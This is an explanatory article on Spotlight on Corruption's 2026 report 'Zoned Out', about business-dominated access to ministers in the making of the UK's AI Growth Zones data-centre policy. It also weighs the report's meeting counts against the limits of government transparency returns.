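# Spotlight on Corruption's report on public exclusion from UK AI Growth Zones policy

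## What are AI Growth Zones, and who is Spotlight on Corruption?

On 27 October 2026 the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption published *Zoned Out*, a report on how the UK government made its policy on AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for very large data centres. The group found that the government held no national public consultation on the policy and that businesses dominated access to ministers and senior officials. It asked for a pause on new zones and new AI data centres until the government sets strict criteria for them.

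A data centre is a warehouse-like building that houses computers, and almost all digital activity relies on one. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, sorts them by owner and use. An organisation may run a data centre for its own purposes or rent space in one that another company operates. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build their own on a massive scale. AI data centres specialise in the heavy computing that AI development needs. In September 2024 the government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status it also gives to energy and water systems.

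Operators state the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, rather than floor area. The figure is the most power the site can draw at any moment, which determines how much equipment can run there. The UK's data centres total about 2,000 MW, or 2 gigawatts (GW), and use around 2.5% of the country's electricity, according to Clark and colleagues. The government estimates that the UK will need about 6 GW by 2030.

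An AI Growth Zone is a place that the government considers capable of supporting data centres of more than 500 MW. A single zone of that size would equal a quarter of the UK's current data centre capacity. *Government fires starting gun on AI Growth Zones*, the UK government press release that opened the bidding, describes 500 MW as enough to power roughly two million homes.

Bidders could offer a site as "capable" if it already had a 500 MW connection or if they had "a clear vision" of how to get the extra power. Computer Weekly reported that the government planned to start with 100 MW at Culham in Oxfordshire, the first zone, and scale up to 500 MW.

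Designation, the government's decision to name an area an AI Growth Zone, also does not grant planning permission. Developers still have to apply for that, usually to the local council. The blogger EuropeanPowell (2026) points out in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten large data centres in the North East of England already had planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government named the area a zone. EuropeanPowell advised Spotlight on Corruption on its report and is not a neutral observer of the zones.

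### From the Action Plan to the bidding

The idea came from Matt Clifford, an unpaid adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer. Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published on 13 January 2025. Its Recommendation 4, quoted in the consultancy SQW's *AI Growth Zones*, was to establish the zones "to facilitate the accelerated build out of AI data centres". Clifford also suggested that the government could use the zones to revive places with existing energy capacity, such as post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland.

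The two purposes do not fit together perfectly. In *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, O'Malley observes that operators want as few staff on site as possible and can do much of the work remotely, so a data centre does not attract other firms to the area the way a technology company's offices might. O'Malley thinks the government chose these places largely because they are next to a power source or a strong grid connection, but supports the policy, arguing that Britain needs the computing capacity and has few places to put it.

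The government accepted all of Clifford's recommendations on the day it published them. Its response named Culham as the first zone before bidding had begun, so Culham never competed with other places. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the policy, invited councils, regional authorities and companies to submit expressions of interest between 10 and 28 February 2025. The government told companies that month that their proposals would inform both the choice of sites and "broader policy decisions". The formal application process opened on 30 April, according to the government's notice, *AI Growth Zones* (2025). By then DSIT had received more than 200 expressions of interest, it reported in *Investors and local authorities gear up* (2025). The government expected to announce the first winners in the summer, and it named the North East as a zone in September.

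### The package of November 2025

Bidders applied before the government had decided what a zone would receive. DSIT published the details on 13 November 2025 in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a command paper, which is a paper that ministers formally present to Parliament. The paper's main measures concern the electricity grid, electricity prices and planning.

DSIT called slow grid connections the biggest single obstacle to the zones. A developer who wants a large supply has to join a queue, and speculative projects take up places in it. DSIT proposed giving strategically important projects, including the zones, priority for the capacity freed when other projects drop out of the queue. It also proposed letting the government reserve capacity at a particular connection point before a zone needs it. DSIT would explore with the energy regulator, Ofgem, how developers might build their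 own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network companies. Every data centre project in a zone would also qualify for extra engineering help with its connection. DSIT estimated that these measures together would bring power to sites up to five years sooner.

DSIT proposed an electricity discount for data centres in areas where they would ease pressure on the British grid. Wind farms in Scotland sometimes generate more electricity than the lines running south can carry, and managing the mismatch costs money. A data centre close to the wind farms can lower that cost by using the power there, and the discount would pass on the saving. From April 2027 it would be worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour (the energy that one megawatt of demand uses in an hour) in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, with a review in 2030. DSIT put the saving for a 500 MW data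 centre at up to £80 million a year, which at the Scottish rate corresponds to an average draw of about 380 MW. The department said that other billpayers would bear no extra cost, and left the exact method to a later consultation.

Clark and colleagues write in general terms that data centres in the zones will have lower energy bills. But DSIT gave discount rates for only three areas, and one of them, Cumbria, has no zone. Unless the government has since widened the scheme, the discount covers the zones in Lanarkshire and the North East, but not Oxfordshire or either of the Welsh zones.

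The planning measures apply to England, because Scotland and Wales run their own planning systems. DSIT undertook to do the following:

- consult within three months on changing the National Planning Policy Framework, which guides councils' decisions, so that they give "significant weight" to AI Growth Zones;
- consult in the same period on a National Policy Statement for data centres, the document that sets out how ministers decide applications for the largest schemes;
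- spend £4.5 million on a national team of planning specialists, who would advise councils and give them grants;
- protect land around the zones from competing development, case by case;
- make sure that ministers hear of relevant applications early enough to "call in" a case, which means taking the decision away from the council.

The largest schemes can go through the Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects (NSIP) regime, in which a minister decides instead of the council. DSIT wanted to see whether those decisions could take 12 months instead of 18. The government has since changed the framework so that English councils must give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres. It has also published a draft of the National Policy Statement.

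Each zone would get an initial £5 million to help local firms adopt AI and to support skills and start-ups. Councils in England would also keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, from their zone for 25 years. DSIT valued this at around £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. O'Malley compared these sums with the £383.3 million budget of Bridgend council, which hosts the South Wales zone, and estimated that they would add about 1% to it. That estimate may be too high, because DSIT offered the business rates measure to English councils and Bridgend is in Wales.

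DSIT also set up a Delivery Unit to give companies wanting to invest or build in a zone a single point of contact. One team would find sites and investors and take them through assessment. Another would give each zone an account manager and a taskforce, which would work partly on benefits for local people. The policy was therefore designed to involve frequent contact with companies. That alone would have caused some imbalance in who met the government, but it does not explain why other groups had so little contact.

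Ministers said the package could unlock up to £100 billion of investment. No company had promised this sum, which was a projection based on added capacity. In the notes to its press release of the same day, *AI Growth Zones to create thousands of jobs*, the UK government estimated that faster delivery could allow up to 4 GW of extra capacity, which would equate to £109 billion.

### The five zones

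The government has designated five zones, two in England, two in Wales and one in Scotland.

| Zone | Site | Date of designation |
|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | Culham Campus, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority | 13 January 2025 |
| North East England | Blyth and Cobalt Park | 16 September 2025 |
| North Wales | Prosperity Parc on Anglesey, and Trawsfynydd in Gwynedd | 13 November 2025 |
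| South Wales | Bridgend, including the former Ford plant | November 2025, after the 13th |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | A campus that the UK company DataVita is to build with CoreWeave | 29 January 2026 |

The dates for North Wales and Lanarkshire come from ministers' statements to Parliament. The date for the North East comes from the government's press release, though Wikipedia's *Draft:AI Growth Zones* gives the following day. O'Malley gives only the month for South Wales, but the government counted three zones on 13 November, so Bridgend must have come later.

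The zones were at very different stages when the government named them. North Wales had a consortium that included the ferry company Stena Line, Anglesey council and Bangor University, but no investment partner. Lanarkshire had a developer, a plan for up to 500 MW of computing and £8.2 billion of expected private investment. Ministers expected the five zones to support up to 15,000 jobs and at least £28 billion of private investment, according to the statement that announced the Lanarkshire zone, UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026).

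Most of those jobs will probably not be permanent posts inside data centres. Clark and colleagues call the number of jobs that data centres create "relatively modest" for their size and cost. In their example, a £10 billion campus at Blyth with room for up to ten data centres should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site. Construction employs more people, but only temporarily.

### A new government, and the end of DSIT

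Starmer's Labour government carried out everything described so far. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer as prime minister and immediately abolished DSIT. Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* on 20 July that Jonathan Reynolds would return as business secretary, with science added to the job. Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall, who had each run the zones policy as technology secretary, left the government in the same reshuffle.

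According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), DSIT's work went to three departments. The Cabinet Office took responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, would drive the overall strategy. Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

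The Cabinet Office did not mention data centres, AI Growth Zones or the Delivery Unit in this account. Responsibility for them could plausibly have gone to the Cabinet Office, which now held AI strategy, to the business department, which had taken on support for infrastructure, or to a new unit called No.10 North, which had taken over policy on local economic growth. Two weeks later the matter was still unresolved. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that the media had reported where DSIT's teams would go but that ministers had left it "unconfirmed", according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). Anyone with a concern about a zone that summer would have had trouble finding out which minister to write to.

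*Zoned Out* covers meetings from July 2024 to June 2026, all under the Starmer government, but its recommendations reached Burnham's. The new government has kept the five zones and by late November had added none. Its own actions on data centres include the Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, a voluntary set of tests for developers.

### Spotlight on Corruption

Spotlight on Corruption is a London charity with eight staff. It was registered on 18 October 2019, according to Open Charities' *Spotlight On Corruption LTD*. It usually works on the enforcement of anti-corruption law, so data centres are outside its normal field. Its researchers monitor corruption and economic crime cases in the courts of England and Wales, track prosecutions and the recovery of stolen assets, and publish analysis of how well the authorities perform. The charity goes to court itself as a last resort. It has also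 campaigned against the "golden visa", which gave wealthy investors a route to living in the UK.

Kamila Kingstone and Susan Hawley wrote *Zoned Out*. Kingstone leads policy and campaigns in the charity's Defending Democracy programme, and Hawley is the charity's executive director.

*Who funds us?* lists the charity's donors, with sums and dates. Most are trusts and foundations, and none is an AI company or government department. The largest grant comes from the Joffe Charitable Trust, which is giving £810,000 over three years from July 2025. Other donors include the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, the Sigrid Rausing Trust and Open Society Foundations.

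The Friends Provident Charitable Foundation gave Spotlight on Corruption £104,300 over two years from June 2024 for work on "more equal access to key economic decision-makers in government", a subject close to that of *Zoned Out*. The grant period almost exactly matches the period the report covers, although Spotlight does not tie the report to any particular donor. The funding gives Spotlight a reason to look for unequal access, which is relevant when judging the report's explanations of the meetings it counts. The counts are easier to test, since anyone can compare them with the lists of meetings that departments publish.

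In an earlier study, the charity Spotlight on Corruption found that the business groups that gave government departments the most corporate hospitality also got the most meetings with those departments' ministers and senior officials.

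## What did the report count, and what did it find?

Spotlight on Corruption found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside organisations about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups in that time and no environmental NGOs.

The counts come from transparency returns, the lists of outside meetings that government departments publish. Spotlight searched the returns of 11 departments, according to Smoke (2026) in *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres*, an article for the left-wing news site Novara Media. The search covered meetings held by ministers and by the two most senior ranks of civil servant, permanent secretaries and directors general. Spotlight also obtained minutes of several meetings through requests under the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act 2000.

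### What the returns contain

DSIT published records of its ministers' meetings quarterly, some months after each quarter ended. The record for January to March 2026 is dated 3 July 2026. With a similar delay for the next quarter, a report published in October could cover meetings only up to about June 2026.

Each line of a return lists the minister's name, the date, the organisation and a short phrase for the purpose. It does not record who asked for the meeting, how long it lasted or what anyone said. Anyone using the returns has to decide from the purpose line whether a meeting was about data centres, which is often hard. Spotlight's summary of *Zoned Out* does not include the rule Spotlight used to decide.

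The return that DSIT (2025) published for January to March 2025 has many examples. In March, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met the chip company Groq and the data centre developer Vantage, in each case "To discuss AI, energy, and digital infrastructure". Both meetings almost certainly belong in a count of data centre meetings. A meeting with OpenAI the same week, about AI, digital infrastructure and the use of technology in public services, might or might not belong. Very few entries mention AI Growth Zones. One is a February meeting with Steve Rotheram, the mayor of the Liverpool region, about how to express interest in hosting a zone. Another is a meeting between the minister Ian Murray and the technology company Hypertec, listed in the return that DSIT (2026) published for October to December 2025.

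One such decision can change the totals. On 20 March 2025 Kyle held a round table with 30 people, about half of them from universities and research institutes and the rest mostly from technology and investment firms. "Infrastructure" was one of six or so topics. Spotlight's figures work out to only about nine appearances by academics in two years, so Spotlight probably left this meeting out or counted institutions instead of people.

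The purpose lines can also be incomplete, so a researcher working only from the returns could miss topics that were discussed. DSIT's return has four entries for Kyle and the AI company Anthropic in the first quarter of 2025, and none mentions energy. But Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), which draws on documents about the same meetings, reports that Kyle and the company discussed the energy demands of AI.

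Only a large number of misclassified meetings would overturn the main result, however. Spotlight counted 242 appearances by businesses at ministers' meetings, out of an implied total of 305. If it had missed another 40 appearances by academics, charities and councils, and none by businesses, businesses would still make up 70% of the total.

### Who met ministers

Most of the detailed figures come from EuropeanPowell, who advised on *Zoned Out* and published an account of it on the same day. By that account, businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings on data centres, with 137 different businesses appearing 242 times in total. Think tanks and research institutions made up 3.6% and academics 3%. Ministers met with a trade union once.

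Neither Spotlight's summary nor EuropeanPowell's account gives the total number of appearances, but dividing 242 by 0.793 gives about 305. The 79.3% must be a share of appearances, so a company that met ministers five times counts five times. It can't be a share of different organisations, because 137 businesses would be 79.7% of 172 organisations or 79.2% of 173, and no whole number gives 79.3%.

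The figures marked "about" in the table are rough numbers calculated from the total and the published percentages.

| Kind of organisation | Share of appearances | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 79.3% | 242 |
| Think tanks and research institutions | 3.6% | about 11 |
| Academics | 3% | about 9 |
| Community groups | under 1% | 2 |
| Trade unions | under 1% | 1 |
| Environmental NGOs | 0% | 0 |
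| All others | about 13% | about 40 |

The last row must include the trade associations, if Spotlight did not count them as businesses, and probably includes councils and public bodies too.

Spotlight's headline figure of 84% includes trade associations such as techUK, which represents technology companies. The 79.3% figure apparently covers only the companies themselves, which is one reason it is lower. If trade associations accounted for the whole difference, they would have made about 14 of the 305 appearances.

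The two figures also measure different things, since the 84% is a share of meetings and the 79.3% is a share of appearances, and one meeting can involve many organisations. If a minister saw three companies separately and then held a round table with a company, a university and a think tank, three of the four meetings (75%) would be with businesses alone, but businesses would make four of the six appearances (67%). Round tables tend to include academics and charities, so businesses will usually have a smaller share of appearances than of meetings.

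Either figure is a fair summary if it is labelled correctly. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) uses the lower figure, but describes it as the share of organisations "lobbying" the government on data centres. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because ministers may have initiated some of these meetings, and the returns do not show whether a company asked for a meeting or was invited.

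Each business appeared less than twice on average, so access was fairly broad among companies, and a handful of American technology giants did not take up all of the ministers' time. Some companies did appear often. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and later became a partner in the Lanarkshire zone, has at least four entries in DSIT's returns for the first and last quarters of 2025 alone.

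Spotlight's shares cover the two years as a whole, so they show little about how lobbying changed over time. Transparency International UK did a separate count, which covers AI in general and includes Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. It found 42 lobbying engagements in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. A business share of around 80% therefore means many more meetings with companies than it would have a few years earlier.

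It is hard to tell how unusual a share of that size is, because a policy meant to attract private investment will involve many meetings with investors, and Spotlight's summary gives no comparable figure for other policies. DSIT's own returns show that in February 2025 Maggie Jones, a DSIT minister, held a round table on the Online Safety Act with 15 organisations, including the NSPCC, Samaritans and Refuge. Nearly all of them were charities or campaign groups. Another DSIT minister, Kanishka Narayan, held a similar one in October 2025, in the same weeks as a run of meetings with AI infrastructure companies. Online safety is not a perfect comparison, because charities had campaigned on it for years and Parliament had already passed a law. Even so, these round tables make it harder to attribute the lack of environmental groups to how ministers' meetings are normally arranged.

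### Community groups and environmental NGOs

Ministers met both community groups after the government had decided to designate their areas. *Zoned Out* names one of them, the Chapelhall Community Development Group in Lanarkshire. According to EuropeanPowell, the group met Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, on 29 January 2026. The government announced the Lanarkshire zone the same day. The meeting could have influenced how the zone would work or what local people might get from it, but it could hardly have changed the decision to create the zone.

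Barber's (2026) press article, *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*, reports the two meetings correctly but then wrongly says that ministers and senior officials met no environmental NGOs or community groups. The mistake probably comes from combining two of Spotlight's findings. No one at any rank Spotlight studied met an environmental NGO, but only the civil servants had no meetings with community groups.

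Kingstone, the report's co-author, makes nearly the same claim in a comment that Barber quotes, saying that DSIT's most senior people drew up the policy without talking to any community groups or environmental NGOs. This is consistent with the counts if the policy for a given area was settled once the government had chosen that area, but not if drawing up the policy includes everything ministers later decided about the zones.

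The finding on environmental NGOs has some independent support. Smoke's own search of DSIT's returns found no environmental organisations in connection with AI Growth Zones in the period before the Action Plan came out in January 2025, in early 2025, or in the weeks before the November 2025 policy paper. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, met the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology and the British Antarctic Survey in January 2025, but these are scientific bodies rather than campaign groups, and the meeting was about the role of research institutes, not data centres.

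The count of zero meetings with environmental NGOs also depends less on Spotlight's method than the 84% figure does. A stricter or looser test of what counts as a data centre meeting would change the 84%, but it would change the zero only if an environmental NGO had met a minister and the purpose line had described the meeting as something else. DSIT told Smoke that it had engaged with environmental organisations in other ways, including correspondence and conferences, which do not appear in the returns.

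### Permanent secretaries and directors general

Civil servants' meetings were even more one-sided. According to EuropeanPowell, 95% of the meetings that permanent secretaries and directors general held on data centres were with businesses, and the other 5% were with regulators. That means none were with community groups, academics, unions or NGOs.

These percentages need more caution than the ministers' figures because neither Spotlight's summary nor EuropeanPowell's account gives the number of meetings behind them. The same split could come from 19 meetings with businesses and one with a regulator, or from 190 and 10. If the total were only 20, one extra meeting with a university would lower the business share to about 90%.

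The senior officials' returns are also vaguer than the ministers'. In DSIT's (2025) list for January to March 2025, several entries for Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, read only "Regular update call". Another official has a nil return for the whole quarter, which means no meetings to declare. If data centres came up in one of the update calls, Spotlight could not have counted it. Any missed conversations could have been with companies or with anyone else, so including them could raise or lower the 95%.

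### When the meetings took place

Ministers met research institutes and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the umbrella body for British unions, on 9 January 2025, two working days before the AI Opportunities Action Plan came out. EuropeanPowell argues that the timing matters as much as the imbalance in numbers. The government was ready to accept the whole plan on the day it came out, so it must have settled most of its response by 9 January, and the TUC could probably have changed little by then.

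But some of the companies had their meetings on the plan in the same week. According to DSIT's return, Kyle met Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on 6 January, Google on 7 January, and Amazon Web Services and the British data centre company Nscale on 8 January. The listed purpose of each meeting was to discuss the plan's objectives. These meetings came only a few days before the TUC's, and the companies too were probably hearing about a finished plan more than shaping it.

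The bigger difference is in the meetings before and after that week. Nscale had already met ministers on 3 December 2024, together with the investment firm Brookfield. In February 2025, while the government was inviting expressions of interest in the zones, Kyle met CoreWeave to discuss the plan and AI infrastructure. The March meetings with Groq, Vantage and Nvidia followed. The TUC's meeting on 9 January appears to be the only one with a trade union in Spotlight's count. Kendall met the TUC on 27 October 2025, but DSIT's return lists the subject as AI and the labour market.

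The second period is the three months before 13 November 2025, when DSIT published the paper that set out what the zones would receive. Ministers met 30 stakeholders on AI infrastructure in that time, and EuropeanPowell reports that all 30 were businesses. DSIT's return covers about half of the period, from the start of October, and supports the claim. It lists at least 12 meetings before 13 November with "AI infrastructure" in the purpose line, all with companies. CoreWeave had three, Cerebras and AI Pathfinder two each, and Groq, Fractile, SambaNova, OpenAI and Nixxy one each. Narayan met CoreWeave two days before the paper came out, and AI Pathfinder and Nixxy the day before.

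This is stronger evidence than the January dates. Companies, other electricity customers and people living nearby all had an interest in the November paper's measures on electricity prices, grid connections and planning. DSIT left some details to later consultations in which other groups would get a say, but by then the government had already announced what it wanted to do.

### What the minutes contain

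The returns give at most the subject of a meeting. To find out what ministers and companies discussed, Spotlight used FOI requests to get minutes of meetings with CoreWeave, Nvidia, the chip designer Arm, and Nscale with Brookfield. EuropeanPowell reports that these minutes contain no reference to local or environmental issues.

The minutes are also redacted, heavily so for Nscale and Brookfield. This weakens the finding a good deal, because the redacted passages could cover water use or local opposition. FOI redactions often protect commercial information, which might well include a company's plans for cooling or power at a particular site. The minutes support only the narrower claim that nobody raised these issues in the parts the government released.

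Electricity is a partial exception to the absence of environmental subjects, if energy counts as one. DSIT's return lists energy among the subjects of Kyle's meeting with Nvidia on 21 March 2025, and according to Tech.eu's documents he also discussed it with Anthropic. But a company that wants a grid connection and a campaigner worried about emissions would ask a minister for very different things when discussing energy. Ministers may therefore have heard a lot about how much power data centres need and very little about how generating it would affect the climate.

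Other FOI requests were about the government's public claims. When the government named the North East as a zone in September 2025, it said the zone was set to attract up to £20 billion of investment. DSIT told Spotlight that this was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and no investor had committed the money.

For most of the zones, the government presented job figures based on a developer's estimate as its own forecast, though developers have every reason to be optimistic about jobs when they are seeking public support. The government had promised 5,000 jobs in the North East, and DSIT acknowledged to the campaign group Foxglove that the developer of the data centres had supplied that estimate. According to EuropeanPowell, DSIT then reused the figure for South Wales and scaled it down to 3,400 for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside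 estimate only for North Wales, from the consultancy Oxford Economics.

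## How far do meeting records show who was heard?

Spotlight's counts come from transparency returns, which record only part of the contact between government and outside organisations. The returns leave out contact with junior officials, messages and calls at every rank, and nearly all meetings held by special advisers, the political appointees who advise ministers. Some of the unrecorded contact was with technology companies, and some may have been with environmental groups, which DSIT maintained it had engaged.

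### What departments have to publish

Every quarter, departments list the meetings that their ministers and permanent secretaries held with outside organisations. Since January 2024 they have also had to list meetings held by directors general and some directors, the next rank down, according to *Levelling the playing field* (Havenhand and Hawley, 2025), a Spotlight on Corruption study of six economic departments. Hawley later co-wrote *Zoned Out*.

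| Contact with outside organisations | What the government publishes |
|---|---|
| Ministers, permanent secretaries and directors general | A list of meetings each quarter |
| Directors | A list of meetings each quarter, for some posts only |
| Special advisers | Gifts, hospitality, and meetings with senior media figures |
| Officials below director | Nothing |
| WhatsApp messages, emails and unplanned phone calls | Nothing |

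The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) followed these rules in its list for special advisers for April to June 2026. The list would have included a dinner that an adviser accepted from a technology company, but the department would have published nothing about a meeting between the two in an office.

Contact in the last two rows usually becomes public only if someone asks for it under the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the American company Palantir had used WhatsApp to lobby Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, about applying its software to GP records. Transparency International UK points out that the exchange came to light through an NGO's FOI request.

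The UK also has a statutory register of lobbyists, but it covers only consultants who lobby ministers or permanent secretaries for paying clients. In-house lobbyists, who lobby for their own employer, need not join, whether they work for a technology company or a large charity. Transparency International UK found that at most 4% of the organisations in the transparency returns were on the register. The register's narrow coverage does little to weaken *Zoned Out*, because an in-house lobbyist's meeting with a minister should still appear in the minister's return.

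The quality of the returns is a bigger problem. Spotlight, Transparency International UK and the campaign group Unlock Democracy studied them for the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which the government set up in 2025 to promote standards in public life. They found that departments published the returns three to six months after the meetings, often described the meetings in generic terms, and left out some that other sources show took place. The ministers' returns alone were spread over 24 web locations each quarter, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Report on government transparency releases suggests “enormous room for improvement”*.

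All three groups campaign for stricter rules, but the Ethics and Integrity Commission has reached much the same view. Its chair, Doug Chalmers, calls the data "patchy and disparate" in the Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*.

Senior officials' returns seem to be the least complete. In the first nine months of 2024, ten senior Treasury officials reported 106 external meetings and another 31 reported none, which Havenhand and Hawley call implausible. If officials working on data centres left out meetings at a similar rate, Spotlight's 95% business share for permanent secretaries and directors general would be based on only a small part of their meetings.

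### Business contact missing from the returns

Varun Chandra, Starmer's chief business adviser, held 16 meetings with executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. Chandra did not have to declare the meetings because he was a special adviser. They became public in May 2026, when the Guardian reported on documents released under FOI.

Executives from Meta, Microsoft and Oracle brought up data centres and AI Growth Zones in talks with Starmer adviser Varun Chandra, according to notes described in Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*. Chandra offered to help Oracle's UK head, Siobhan Wilson, meet the prime minister. Over the same period, the government was developing energy subsidies and help with planning for the zones, according to the Guardian text in Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16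 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*.

Adding these meetings would hardly change Spotlight's percentages. If all 16 had been about data centres, with one company at each, the business share of appearances would rise from 79% to 80%. The meetings matter more as evidence of the kind of access companies had. An adviser who can arrange a conversation with the prime minister may be more useful to a company than a junior minister, whose meetings do appear in the returns.

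Special advisers also meet companies socially. In *The 700 freebies* (Geoghegan, 2026), the news site Democracy for Sale counted more than 700 occasions since the 2024 election when special advisers accepted hospitality from companies, trade associations or lobbying firms with an interest in government policy. Chandra accepted 47 meals and event invitations. The advisers declared all of this hospitality, as the rules require, but did not have to say what they discussed, so the declarations do not show how much of the conversation was about data centres.

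EuropeanPowell reports that the returns also omit the meetings of Matt Clifford, who proposed the zones. Clifford was writing the AI Opportunities Action Plan during the second half of 2024, so the months when the idea of the zones took shape may be the worst documented of the policy. Companies could have suggested the idea to him, or environmental groups could have warned him against it, without any record in the returns.

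### Did DSIT hear from environmental groups in other ways?

Officials below the ranks that Spotlight searched do much of the detailed work on a policy. A campaigner worried about water use would probably find it easier to meet one of them than a minister, and the department would not publish a record of the meeting. Such meetings could be common even if *Zoned Out* is correct about ministers and the most senior officials.

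In July 2026 Smoke, reporting for Novara Media, asked DSIT whether it had engaged with environmental organisations when it created the AI Growth Zones policy. DSIT gave no comment on the record. It claimed contact through correspondence and conferences, but only "on background", an arrangement that lets an organisation give a journalist information without publicly standing behind it.

DSIT did not name any of the organisations. When Smoke asked for evidence, DSIT said a formal list would require an FOI request, so Novara made two. One asked which environmental organisations DSIT had engaged with on data centre policy as a whole. The other covered only July 2024 to January 2025, when the government was writing the policy.

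The department refused both requests on grounds of cost. The law lets a department refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of work, and the department said it would need longer than that just to establish whether it held the information.

Environmental groups may have had contact with DSIT despite this refusal, since their letters could have been scattered across dozens of inboxes and taken time to find. But if DSIT had set out to consult these groups, somebody would probably have kept a list of the people invited, which would be quick to find. The refusal is therefore more consistent with occasional letters and chance conversations at conferences than with a planned effort to get their views.

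While waiting for the replies, Novara searched DSIT's returns and again found no environmental groups. It also asked 20 of the country's largest environmental organisations whether they had engaged with the government on AI data centres while it was writing the policy. Nine replied, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, the RSPB and the Rivers Trust. The government had not consulted any of them.

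The other eleven organisations did not reply, and the government could have consulted any of them. A charity that works closely with officials might not want to discuss it with a news site hostile to the policy, in which case the nine that replied would be a misleading sample. But a press office with nothing to report might simply have ignored the email. Novara also approached only large organisations, so its survey would have missed a local wildlife trust or a specialist group on water. Its question covered the period up to January 2025, so the answers do not rule out contact later that year, when DSIT was preparing the November package.

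The article's headline overstates the case in claiming that the evidence contradicts the government. DSIT's claim could be literally true if Greenpeace had sent it a letter that nobody answered. But the nine replies make serious consultation unlikely, because they came from several of the groups a department would be expected to approach first. DSIT also did not invite any environmental NGO to the AI Energy Council, its forum on power for AI.

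After *Zoned Out* was published, the government said it welcomed environmental groups' views, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), which relays the Guardian's story. In that statement, the government did not name any group whose views it had sought while making the policy.

### Proposals to close the gaps

Starmer asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission to review the lobbying rules in March 2026, as the government announced in *Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government* (2026). The Commission published 37 recommendations in July. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) welcomes the main ones:

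- in-house lobbyists would have to register, including those who work for NGOs and small businesses;
- lobbyists would also have to register if they lobbied special advisers, directors general or directors;
- departments would publish returns monthly, with more detail on the purpose of each meeting;
- the returns would cover special advisers' meetings, informal meetings and lobbying by WhatsApp.

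These rules would have put Chandra's 16 meetings on the public record, along with any meeting between an environmental group and a director. Disclosing meetings with environmental groups would have made DSIT's claim to Novara much easier to check. Conversations with more junior officials would still leave no public record.

*Zoned Out* recommends that the government publish detailed monthly data on meetings with AI companies, especially those that special advisers hold. This would show more about the government's contact with business but nothing new about its contact with anyone else, and readers need both to judge whether access was fair.

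Monthly returns and the disclosure of special advisers' meetings would not require an act of Parliament, though registering all lobbyists would, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. But the Labour MP Phil Brickell complained in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (Geoghegan, 2026) that the government had not responded to the Commission's report by 24 November 2026.

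### Is a business share of 84% unusual?

In earlier research for Spotlight, Havenhand and Hawley examined the meeting records of six economic departments from January 2019 to June 2024, under the Conservatives. Businesses made up 82.6% of those who met ministers and senior officials, while civil society and consumer groups, academics and unions together made up 8.2%. The study also covers the first three months of the Labour government.

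| Department | Business share up to June 2024 | Business share, July to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Business and Trade | 92.4% | 80.8% |
| Treasury | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Energy Security and Net Zero | 86.2% | 70.2% |
| DSIT | 81.6% | 69.4% |
| Cabinet Office, including No 10 | 76.5% | 49.8% |

The figures for the Treasury and the Cabinet Office start in 2019. The others start in 2023, when the government created those departments. The sixth department, which closed in 2023, had a share of 80%.

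These percentages are shares of appearances, so they are comparable with the 79.3% in *Zoned Out*, not the headline 84%. However, the earlier study seems to count trade associations as businesses, which would put the matching share for data centres between 79.3% and 84%. DSIT's ministers before the election had a business share of 83.2% across all subjects in 2023 and 2024, so business dominated their successors' meetings on data centres about as much.

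The meetings look more one-sided when compared with Labour's first three months in office. In that quarter, the business share across the five departments combined was about 73%, and DSIT's was lower. But one quarter is a short period, and new ministers may hold more introductory meetings with charities and universities than they do later.

The 95% business share in the most senior officials' meetings on data centres is harder to explain as normal practice. At DSIT, businesses made up only 63.9% of those who met senior officials up to June 2024, far less than for ministers. Eight of the ten organisations that these officials met most often were charities, universities, academies or research institutes. On data centres, however, the business share was higher for the most senior officials than for ministers.

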